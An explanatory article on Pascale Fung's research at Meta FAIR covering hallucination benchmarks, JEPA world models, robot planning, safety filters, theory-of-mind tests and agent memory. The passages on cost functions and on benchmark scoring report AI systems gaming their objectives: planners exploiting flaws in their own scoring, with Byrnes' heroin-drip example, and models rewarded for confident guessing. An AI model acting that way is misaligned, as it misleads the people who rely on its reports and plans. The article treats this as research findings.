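# Pascale Fung at Meta FAIR: embodied agents and world models

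## From hallucination research to embodied agents

Pascale Fung is a computer scientist who has spent most of her career on machines that talk with people. She holds a chair at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). As Senior Director of AI Research at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, she led research on embodied agents, which are AI systems with a visual, virtual or physical form (such as an avatar, smart glasses or a robot) that act in their surroundings or help a person act. She has since left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, the Paris company that Yann LeCun started after quitting as Meta's chief AI scientist. She thinks embodied agents need a model that predicts what will happen around them, a model of the person they are helping, and lasting memory. She also thinks the large language models behind today's chatbots are poorly suited to the job.

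### From speech research to FAIR

Fung earned her doctorate in computer science at Columbia University and worked at AT&T Bell Labs, at BBN and at laboratories in France and Japan. On her homepage, she lists research on dialogue systems, languages with little training data, and "empathetic" human-robot interaction, in which machines recognise emotion, intent, sarcasm and distress from a voice or a face. The IEEE, an engineering society, made her a fellow for "contributions to human-machine interactions". Her interest in what users want and feel therefore long predates her interest in how objects move.

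Before Fung ran research at Meta, she was a Distinguished Consultant on Responsible AI there in 2022, according to HKUST's biography, which also lists her as a visiting researcher at Google in 2023. She directed HKUST's Centre for AI Research from 2018 to 2024. She had joined FAIR by April 2025, when *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring false output from language models, listed both FAIR and HKUST as her affiliations. The Rise of AI conference described her brief at Meta as AI agents and "physical and mental world modeling".

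### The basic terms, at a ticket machine

In a July 2026 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Fung gave an everyday example of what an embodied agent might do. A traveller wearing smart glasses wants to buy a ticket in a Paris metro station she has never visited. The agent in the glasses sees the ticket machine from her viewpoint, and either shows her what to press or buys the ticket on her phone. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* includes a Chinese translation of the talk.

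A language model could help a little. It learns the statistics of text and produces likely words one after another. Many people have written instructions for buying metro tickets, so the model's instructions will often be right. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input, so it can work from the picture of this particular machine. Both are generative models, meaning developers train them to produce the next piece of data in full, whether a word, a pixel or a video frame.

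An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of an image, video or text in compressed form. Two photographs of the same ticket screen, one in glare and one in shadow, may differ in almost every pixel and still have nearly the same embedding.

A world model predicts how a situation will change, in particular after a given action. For example, a world model of a ticket machine might predict that pressing "back" will clear the fare you chose. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling the term "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". LeCun said on a podcast that he means something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". At ICML, Fung defined it slightly differently, as predicting the next action to make a decision.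 The two definitions fit together if the agent uses the model to predict the result of pressing each button, then chooses the one predicted to bring it closest to getting a ticket.

In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) classify avatars, wearable devices and robots as embodied agents. They exclude software agents that exist only on the web, and robots that run on remote control or a fixed script, because such robots lack autonomy. They include smart glasses, which have no limbs, because the agent perceives from the wearer's position and helps the wearer act.

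### Why hallucination led her to world models

According to ICML's biography of Fung, she started research on world modelling after studying "the limitation of generative models due to hallucinations". A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the model's input or training data. Fung says she began working on the problem in 2019. Her group's survey of hallucination appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023 and has more than 7,600 citations, according to French Tech Journal. It covered tasks such as summarisation, translation and dialogue, where a hallucination was text that strayed from a given source.

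In Leiphone's account of the ICML talk, Fung argues that language models cannot predict real physical forces such as gravity in a noisy environment, because they learn about the world second-hand, from what people have written. She also says they are trained for the wrong objective, since training rewards fluent text and an agent needs causal reasoning. They hallucinate because they are optimised to generate content, and she regards hallucination as both a defect and a feature of generative models. In text, she argues, a hallucination may do little harm because the reader can notice it and deal with it afterwards, but on a robot it can cause a collision.

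In the 2025 paper, Fung and colleagues call inefficiency, rather than hallucination, the fundamental flaw. They argue that generative models use capacity on textual and visual detail while missing what planning requires. They treat hallucination as a more practical problem. VLMs do better than text-only models on the group's own planning test, but they "still hallucinate action plans". At the ticket machine, for example, a VLM could give an instruction to press a button that isn't there.

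The "second-hand" point applies well to models that learn only from text, but much less well to a VLM, whose training includes pictures and often video of real events. How much physics a VLM learns has to be tested by experiment.

The danger of an error seems to depend on whether a person can check before the action takes effect, so the contrast between harmless text and dangerous robots is also a bit too simple. Robots often remove the chance to check, but so does a lot of software. Fung's own example includes an agent that buys the ticket by phone, and it could buy the wrong one without having a robot body. A wearer who hears bad advice from her glasses can still look at the machine and ignore the advice.

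### What HalluLens measures

Hallucinations may be hard to check even when a reader has the chance. Bang and colleagues, with Fung as the last author, make this point in presenting their benchmark, where they separate two types of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the input, such as a claim in a summary that isn't in the original article. Anyone with the article can spot it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and is much harder to verify because the relevant passage could be anywhere in that data.

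They also distinguish hallucination from factual error. A model whose training data end in September 2023 might answer that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that was false, since Paris had hosted the Games, but the answer is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user instead supplies a document claiming that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris did host the Games.

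This distinction complicates the comparison between hallucinations and robot collisions. A robot that ignores a chair in its camera image has made something like an intrinsic hallucination. But if it predicts a clear corridor because the corridor was always clear in its training data, it has not hallucinated under HalluLens's definitions, even though it will still hit the chair. Physical safety depends on being right about the current state of the world, and a model could fail at that even with a perfect HalluLens score.

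The benchmark adds three tests for extrinsic hallucination. PreciseWikiQA asks 5,000 short factual questions, which a language model writes afresh from Wikipedia pages so that developers cannot train on them in advance. LongWiki asks for longer answers, splits each into separate claims and checks the claims against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", where the right response is to decline. Bang and colleagues ran 13 models, all now old. Four of their PreciseWikiQA results show the pattern:

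| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but it also answered about 43% of all the questions incorrectly. The large Llama model answered roughly 12% incorrectly and declined more than half. Which model counts as more reliable depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are. One might prefer GPT-4o for trivia, but the Llama pattern looks better for an agent that is about to move something heavy. Still, few people will use an assistant that declines half their requests.

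PreciseWikiQA assumes that the models had Wikipedia in their training data and should therefore know the answers. This is plausible, but it means that in practice the test compares answers with Wikipedia rather than with the training data. Researchers have kept using the benchmark. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses all three of its tasks.

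### Whether generative models have to hallucinate

Fung's case for a different kind of model is much stronger if hallucination follows from the generative objective. The best theoretical support for that idea is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They prove that the first stage of training, in which a model fits the distribution of a large body of text, leads to errors even when the text contains none.

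Their trick is to turn generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take a mixture, half valid statements and half errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. Call the share it sorts wrongly err_iiv (for "is it valid"). Then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data give no clue to someone's birthday, sorting right from wrong is close to a coin toss, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches 1. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, one should expect the model to get at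 least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this first stage.

So training does produce hallucinations, as Fung holds, but Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that next-word prediction is to blame. Their proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, however it produces its words. It does not cover a model that predicts only embeddings, but the intuition behind it seems to carry over, because any predictor has to guess where the data don't settle a question. A world model with no training data on this ticket machine would also have to guess what the unlabelled button does.

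A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound allows this because such a model has a large δ, since it no longer resembles the text it was trained on. Later training can push a model part of the way in that direction, and Kalai and colleagues attribute its limited effect to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong one or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters tend to prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings makes the confident guessing worse.

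*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof treats the language model only as a computable function that must match another one, so it doesn't favor world models, which are also computable functions. The result is also compatible with a hallucination rate low enough for many uses.

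Fung's own group has lowered the hallucination rate inside existing language models. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity when it hedged its answers and when it answered flatly. The average difference gave a single direction that controls how doubtful the wording sounds. They then adjusted the activity along that direction to better match the wording to the model's actual uncertainty, which they estimated from how much its answers varied in meaning across repeated samples. Confident hallucinations fell by about 30% in relative terms. For a small Llama model, they fell from 32.4% of answers to 22.3% on average, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement comes from turning confident wrong answers into hedges and refusals,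 since the method gives the model no new knowledge.

Leading models have improved a lot since then. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a set of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 in 40, compared with 10 in 70 under HalluLens's formula. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

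All three are generative models, so the generative objective alone cannot determine how often a model bluffs. A model can also have a low rate without refusing everything. Carbon also has the highest net score on the test, 54 on a scale from -100 to 100. The score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the newer version of the test has dropped questions that had become too easy.

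Hallucination on its own is thus a weaker reason to abandon generative models than Fung's account suggests. Developers can reduce the rate a lot, mainly by getting models to decline when they would otherwise guess. That remedy suits a chatbot better than a robot. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen can't just decline to continue, because stopping abruptly is also an action with consequences. It needs to estimate where each available movement would lead, and a test of birthdays and business law doesn't measure that ability. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, the agent predicts the outcomes of possible actions and compares them with its goal before it moves.

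## June 2025: the case for planning with a physical world model

In June 2025, Fung and 20 co-authors published *Embodied AI Agents*, which sets out a research programme. The paper contains no new experiments. Its results come from separate projects, many of them at Meta, so the strength of its argument depends on them.

An agent's body determines what it has to plan. A virtual agent, such as an avatar in a therapy app or a game, plans speech, facial expressions and gestures, and may also have to move a simulated body. A wearable agent plans the user's actions, such as the next step of a recipe, and decides whether to show or say it and when to speak up. A robot has to plan its own movements and break a request like "clean up the kitchen" into smaller jobs, such as finding the dirty dishes and emptying the dishwasher first. Fung and colleagues want all of these agents to have a world model.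 To model the physical world, an agent has to represent objects, where they are, how they move and what causes what.

### The planning loop

The design comes from LeCun, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules, four of which do most of the planning. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. An actor proposes sequences of actions. The world model predicts the state that each sequence would lead to, and a cost module gives each predicted state a single score, where lower is better. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and replans, so it can correct a bad prediction before going far wrong. Engineers call this model predictive control and have long used it with hand-written equations of motion; the new part is learning the model from data.

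In the version that Fung and colleagues present for a robot arm, the goal is a photograph of the finished job, and the planner solves

$$(a_1^*,\dots,a_T^*) = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here z is the embedding of the current camera image, s is the position of the robot's hand, and z_g is the embedding of the goal photograph. P predicts the embedding after the robot has taken actions a₁ to a_T. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, ignoring minus signs.

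Suppose a robot has to move a full mug to a coaster on the far side of a laptop, and embeddings have just three numbers. The goal photograph has the embedding (4, 2, 0). Plan A carries the mug straight over the laptop, with a predicted result of (3.8, 2.1, 0.1). Plan B goes around the laptop and stops a little short of the coaster, with a predicted result of (3.5, 2.2, 0.2).

- Plan A: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4
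- Plan B: 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9

The planner chooses A. Adding a penalty of 5 times the predicted probability of spilling coffee on the laptop would penalize A by 1.5 (a 30% chance) and B by 0.1 (a 2% chance).

- Plan A: 0.4 + 5 × 0.30 = 1.9
- Plan B: 0.9 + 5 × 0.02 = 1.0

The planner now chooses B, makes the first movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Its choice changed because someone decided how much a wet laptop matters, while the model's predictions of where the mug ends up stayed the same.

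### A robot arm that plans this way

FAIR had already built a working version of this loop without the penalty. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a video model that uses a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the embedding of what comes next rather than its pixels or words. They first trained it on more than a million hours of video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict their embeddings. They then froze the part that turns images into embeddings and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. These clips included a record of the arm's movements, but no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

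To choose a movement, the planner samples 800 candidates at random, keeps the best ones, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. This search is called the cross-entropy method, and it takes 16 seconds per movement. Real embeddings are much bigger than those in the mug example, with about 360,000 numbers per image.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that imitates human demonstrations and turns images into movements without a search. In one lab, they also ran the planning loop with Cosmos, a generative video model they had adapted to the same robot data. Each task had ten trials per lab.

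| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

This is good evidence that a model trained mostly by watching video can control a robot in an unfamiliar room. The comparison with Cosmos is harder to interpret. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many candidates, so its results reflect both the quality of its predictions and a less thorough search. The comparison is still partly fair, because speed is one of the arguments for predicting embeddings. Oddly, the arm succeeded much more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, so the two tests probably differed in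 more than length.

The arm also had a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner spent a fixed number of steps on each. The researchers also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

### Movements and steps

Those photographs took the place of high-level planning, which Fung and colleagues want a world model to do. High-level planning chooses human-scale steps such as "insert the battery", while low-level planning chooses movements. V-JEPA 2-AC does only low-level planning. Each of its actions moves the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres, and a conventional controller works out the forces in the joints. Fung and colleagues expect learned models to be too big to run more than about 20 times a second, so they would leave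 faster control to conventional methods.

A planner can't simply string small movements together to do a long task. The pick-and-place tasks took 18 steps. With ten possible movements at each step, there would be 10¹⁸ possible sequences, whereas three high-level steps with ten options each would give only 1,000. Prediction errors also build up because the model predicts each state from its own previous prediction.

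LeCun's answer is a hierarchy in which the upper level plans the steps and each step becomes a goal for the level below. Meta AI gives the example of a cook making crêpes, who will predictably fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and ladle out the batter, even though no one could predict the path of the cook's hands for more than a moment. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that V-JEPA 2 predicts at only one time scale and names hierarchical models as the next thing to work on. Zhang and colleagues have since demonstrated the potential of hierarchical planning, according to *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars.

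Fung and colleagues concede that high-level planning has its own problem. Simulating everything that might follow from "install the shelf", or scoring an open-ended plan objectively, is much harder than checking whether a gripper has moved ten centimetres to the left.

### What generative models and policies offer

Fung and colleagues think generative models waste capacity on irrelevant detail. A driver, for example, needs to anticipate the other cars, but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road. A model that generates the next video frame has to include the leaves, while a JEPA can leave them out. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, offers some independent support. It describes a study in which training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, made its embeddings informative about actions.

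But these models can also leave out details that matter. Fung and colleagues say that the models' usefulness depends on how well the embedding captures the causal structure of the task, and more recent experiments suggest this is a serious condition. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that three standard ways of training such models all produced embeddings that mixed up tipped and upright cups. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38–52% of trials on the cup task. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) also finds that the encoder, which produces the embeddings, can omit physical information that planning requires, and that extra training on physical quantities helps.

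This seems like the best argument for generative models. Training a model to draw the cup encourages it to track which way up the cup is. The model may also predict the leaves unnecessarily, but nobody has to work out in advance which details will matter, and a person can watch the predicted video and spot errors. Researchers have already used such models to train robot policies inside simulated video. In September 2026, AD-E2E-JEPA still called it unclear whether generative models get the physics right, though that paper favours the rival design. Fung and colleagues also use some generation, since VLWM, their high-level planner, writes its predictions as text.

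VLAs are a different kind of rival because they don't need to predict outcomes. Fung and colleagues credit recent ones with folding laundry and tidying rooms. They take instructions in ordinary language, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needs a photograph of the result. They also respond without a search, which helps when an event such as a falling mug leaves no time for 16 seconds of planning. But they need many clean demonstrations, and in 2025 they mostly worked in settings similar to the ones in those demonstrations. Octo is an early example, so its poor scores are weak evidence about the VLAs of late 2026.

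Fung and colleagues ultimately want to combine world models with policies. In the system they sketch for robots, a policy proposes an action, a world model predicts the result, and a cost model scores it. If the predicted result is a failure, the agent searches for a better action. This is more modest and more plausible than replacing generative models and policies, but it depends heavily on whether the world model catches the policy's mistakes.

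### When the penalty fails

Fung and colleagues say that world models will make agents safer, and the obvious place to add safety constraints is the cost function. The V-JEPA 2-AC results don't test this claim, because the model's cost function contains only the distance to the goal.

In the mug example, the penalty led the planner to reject plan A because the model predicted a 30% chance of a spill. If the model had predicted 5%, plan A's total cost would have been 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, and the planner would have gone back to plan A, which carries the coffee over the keyboard. If the cost function had left out spills, even a perfect prediction of them would not have changed the planner's choice.

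*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a cost function covering only collisions may miss excessive force, spills, dropped objects and moving too close to people. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, takes this criticism further in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun suggested hard-wiring drives into the cost module, such as a reward for perceiving joy in people nearby. Byrnes replies that no one knows how to specify such a drive. One could train a classifier to recognise joy on video, but a capable planner would search for whatever scores highest, which might include people strapped to beds on heroin drips. He is worried about systems far more capable than a robot arm, but small experiments already show a search finding the flaws in its own scoring.

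*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, studied planners that improve a plan by following the slope of the predicted cost. The predicted distance to the goal fell, but the real distance did not. The cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, showed almost no gap between the two on the paper's maze task.

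Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, also found no problem on the maze, but on a task that required going through a door between two rooms, more searching made the plans worse. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted cost kept improving. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind. The predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones.

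Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended the search failing 14–68% of the problems they had solved earlier in it. The other six lost at most 8%. Some of the trouble on the door task came from faulty position labels in the training data, and a repair that takes fairly little compute raised success to 76%. It uses a small network to infer which movements would have produced the predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions don't match. Tian and colleagues didn't test V-JEPA 2-AC, whose short search and constant replanning probably make this kind of error less likely.

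None of these experiments measured harm directly, but researchers have also studied world models as safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it with a safer one if necessary. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a real robot arm holding an open bag of Skittles. When the human operator tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter predicted a spill, which is hard to describe in hand-written equations, and overrode the operator. This is roughly what Fung and colleagues hope for.

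The same approach does worse when the danger is unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on a simulated car that never entered one of the danger zones. The model predicted that a car driving into that zone would jump to a safe place. They also tested a simulated arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter and 30% with an ordinary one. A filter that also treats uncertain predictions as dangerous cut failures to 20%. However, it overrode about 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and more trials ran out of time. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't help if the embedding has lost the relevant fact, as with the tipped cups. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026)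 explains that when a safe and an unsafe state share an embedding, the filter has to treat them alike.

Another problem with a penalty is that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard limit instead. Its system converts a JEPA's predictions into physical positions, adds a margin based on its errors in earlier runs, and rejects any plan that might break a rule within that margin. If no plan passes, the vehicle stops. In simulated parking of a tractor with a trailer, unsafe runs fell from 34.4% to zero and successful ones rose from 60.4% to 82.3%. Zero violations in 288 trials is impressive but is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still.

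Being able to stop seems to matter a lot. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes a planner with a safety constraint but no fallback. Between a fifth and a quarter of its runs ended in a violation, and in most of those runs the model had correctly flagged the plan as unsafe. So the agent needs something safe to do when every plan looks bad, and stopping may not be safe for the robot with the pan of boiling water.

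Many of these failures happen in situations the training data don't cover. Fung and colleagues' long-term proposal is to combine learning by observation, which they call System A, with learning by action, System B. Observations are plentiful and easy to collect, but they make it hard to tell causes from coincidences. Acting reveals causes but takes a huge number of attempts. System A would give System B a compact model to plan with, and System B would collect the data that the model lacks. This is sensible, but more data may not be enough. When Agrawal and colleagues retrained a model on the real outcomes of its planner's own plans, gradient-based planning did not improve. Learning about harm by acting also means causing some harm. The Skittles filter learned from 150 deliberate spills, which would be dangerous to repeat with boiling water.

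## June 2025: user models, memory and the risks they bring

Fung and colleagues want an embodied agent to model the person it is helping as well as the physical world, because a robot that predicts physical events correctly can still bring coffee to someone who wanted tea. They call the model of the person a mental world model. It represents the person's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions, which the agent infers from what it sees and hears, including words, tone of voice and facial expressions. Psychologists call the same ability in people "theory of mind".

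A goal is an outcome the person wants, and an intention is what she plans to do to get it. Someone might have the goal of reaching work on time and the intention of catching the 8:15 train. If the railway cancels the train, a good assistant should drop that intention but still treat reaching work on time as the goal.

Fung and colleagues want the agent to describe all this in text, along with what the person is paying attention to, remembers and believes about other people's beliefs. This is a little surprising given their complaints about models that predict words, but text suits beliefs better than it suits the movements of a gripper. A user could also read an entry such as "thinks the meeting is at three" and correct it.

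### Where Ana looks for her keys

Suppose Ana drops her keys in the hall drawer and goes to shower. Her partner finds them and hangs them on a hook by the front door. A household robot sees all of this. Ana comes back with her coat on and opens the drawer, which has some pens in it.

The robot's physical world model is right about where the keys are. But if it has no model of Ana's beliefs, it will probably misunderstand why she opened the drawer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review from the telecoms company ZTE, describe a common way to infer mental states from behaviour, which uses Bayes' rule. In its simplest form,

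$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose Ana's coat suggests a 70% chance that she wants her keys and a 30% chance that she wants a pen. If she wants a pen, there is a 90% chance that she opens the drawer. If she wants her keys, a robot that assumes she knows everything it knows would expect her to look on the hook, and would put the chance of her opening the drawer at only 5%. A robot that tracks her beliefs would put that chance at 90%.

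- Without her beliefs: keys 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, pen 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the chance that she wants her keys is 11%.
- With her beliefs: keys 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, pen 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the chance is 70%.

The first robot hands Ana a pen. The second tells her that the keys are on the hook.

Smart glasses would do worse here than the robot because they capture only what Ana sees, and she missed the move. They could still remind her of things she saw and then forgot, so memory is especially important for a wearable agent.

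### Testing whether models track beliefs

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that generates stories like Ana's and questions about them. Fixed rules determine how each action, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact, changes the world and who learns about it. A character may also watch in secret, or miss an event while looking at a phone. Because the program tracks what each character believes, it can work out where Ana thinks the keys are, or where her partner thinks she will look, without relying on a language model. In a human check of 100 questions, 99% of the answers agreed with the program's.

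The program also uses A* search to find stories that a particular model gets wrong. The search builds each story a few actions at a time and favours versions on which the model's accuracy is low. In the worst categories, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 9%, partly because the search selects for failures. On a random sample of questions from stories generated this way, Llama scored 57% and GPT-4o scored 61%.

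GPT-4o also did worse on questions that every character would answer the same way (37%) than on those where the answers could differ (58%). Much of its trouble was therefore in keeping track of where things were, rather than in reasoning about characters' false beliefs.

Those models are old now. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put almost all of its probability on the place where a character wrongly believed an object to be, while GPT-4o put only 43% there in one version of the test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the ExploreToM task by giving models a belief to produce in a character and letting them move people and objects to do it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks, more than the human participants, though its success varied more across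 settings. Agents may therefore not need a new kind of model to track beliefs, at least in text.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), Gu and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered more than 95% of questions about a character's mental state, but fewer than half of the questions about what the character would do next. Such a model might correctly answer that Ana doesn't know her keys have been moved from the hook, yet predict that she will look for them in their new location. *OmniToM* (2026), which tests whether models can write out the beliefs of everyone in a story, reports that across 895 stories they often get the facts right but not who knows them.

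Training can help, although some of the reported gains are doubtful. Sclar and colleagues raised a small Llama model's score on an older test, ToMi, from 68% to 95% by training it on their ExploreToM stories. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that four of eight popular datasets, including ToMi and ExploreToM, have shortcuts that let a model answer without reasoning about anyone's mind. When they trained a Qwen model on ExploreToM, its score on that dataset rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on another test, Hi-ToM, fell from 44% to about 35%. Sclar and colleagues had reported a large gain on Hi-ToM with their Llama model. Both Hi-ToM results are hard to interpret because that test has a shortcut too.

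Zhong and colleagues got more convincing results with cleaner data. On MuMA-ToM, which combines video and dialogue from two people in a household, reinforcement learning raised a small VLM's score from 43% to 81%, compared with 93.5% for people.

### Guessing what the wearer wants

A user model also has to infer goals, usually from messier evidence than a written story. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. They had 348 participants wear camera glasses and act out everyday scripts, which produced 3,477 recordings. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and has a different kind of item left over. The model should infer that the goal is to look up whether that item is recyclable. The models also received transcribed speech, invented phone data such as calendars and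 messages, and descriptions of the wearer's earlier recordings.

On a subset of clips that needed only sound and video, people picked the right goal from four similar ones 93% of the time, and the best VLM did so 84% of the time. When the models had to state the goal themselves, the best one, GPT-4.1, scored about 55%. The language model that judged the answers gave half a point for borderline ones, so fewer than 55% may have been clearly relevant. This open-ended test is closer to real use, where the glasses don't get a list of four goals that includes the right one.

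Veerabadran and colleagues assume the wearer has already asked for help. Fung and colleagues want agents that also choose when to speak, and testing that would require many recordings where the agent should stay silent.

### From a definition to a working model

Fung and colleagues list what a user model should contain, but say little about how the parts interact. Liu and colleagues credit them with the formal definition and develop it. In their account, a physical event changes a person's beliefs only if she observes it. Her beliefs help predict her next action, which changes the physical world again. The parts of the user model also affect each other. For example, finding the drawer empty changes Ana's belief, may make her anxious, and could make leaving on time seem more urgent.

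Most existing systems update only one part. They also tend to treat a belief as either present or absent, so they can't easily represent Ana suspecting that she left her keys at work. A common scheme places emotions on scales of pleasantness and arousal, which puts anger and fear close together even though an assistant should respond to them very differently.

*Mind Modeling* (2026), a mostly conceptual proposal, treats each inference about a user as a hypothesis that the agent must store and revise over many interactions.

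### A day in working memory

Fung and colleagues describe three kinds of memory in existing systems:

- The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They hold general knowledge, but their number is fixed, changing them is slow, and teaching the model new things can make it forget old ones.
- Working memory holds what the model is processing at the moment. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, this is a cache with an entry for every token, which is a piece of a word or an image. Writing to it is fast and new entries don't overwrite old ones, but it grows in proportion to the length of the interaction.
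- An external store is a database that the system searches for relevant entries. It keeps the cost of computation down, but it stores everything uncompressed, and the model can use only what the search finds.

The following calculation shows how fast working memory would grow on smart glasses. It assumes a fairly small transformer with 32 layers, each of which stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. The glasses take one picture per second, and each picture becomes 256 tokens.

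- One token: 32 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes
- One second: 256 tokens, or about 34 megabytes
- One hour: about 121 gigabytes
- A 16-hour day: about 1.9 terabytes

Ordinary compressed video of the same day, at one megabit per second, would take about 7 gigabytes. A cache one-hundredth the size would still reach 19 gigabytes on the first day and 7 terabytes by the end of the year.

This is why Fung and colleagues want an episodic memory, which would keep a lasting, compressed record of particular past events and grow more slowly than the time spent with the user. If it grew with the square root of time, a memory of 19 gigabytes after a day would reach only about 370 gigabytes after a year. They have no design yet but plan to study methods that let a model keep learning while in use.

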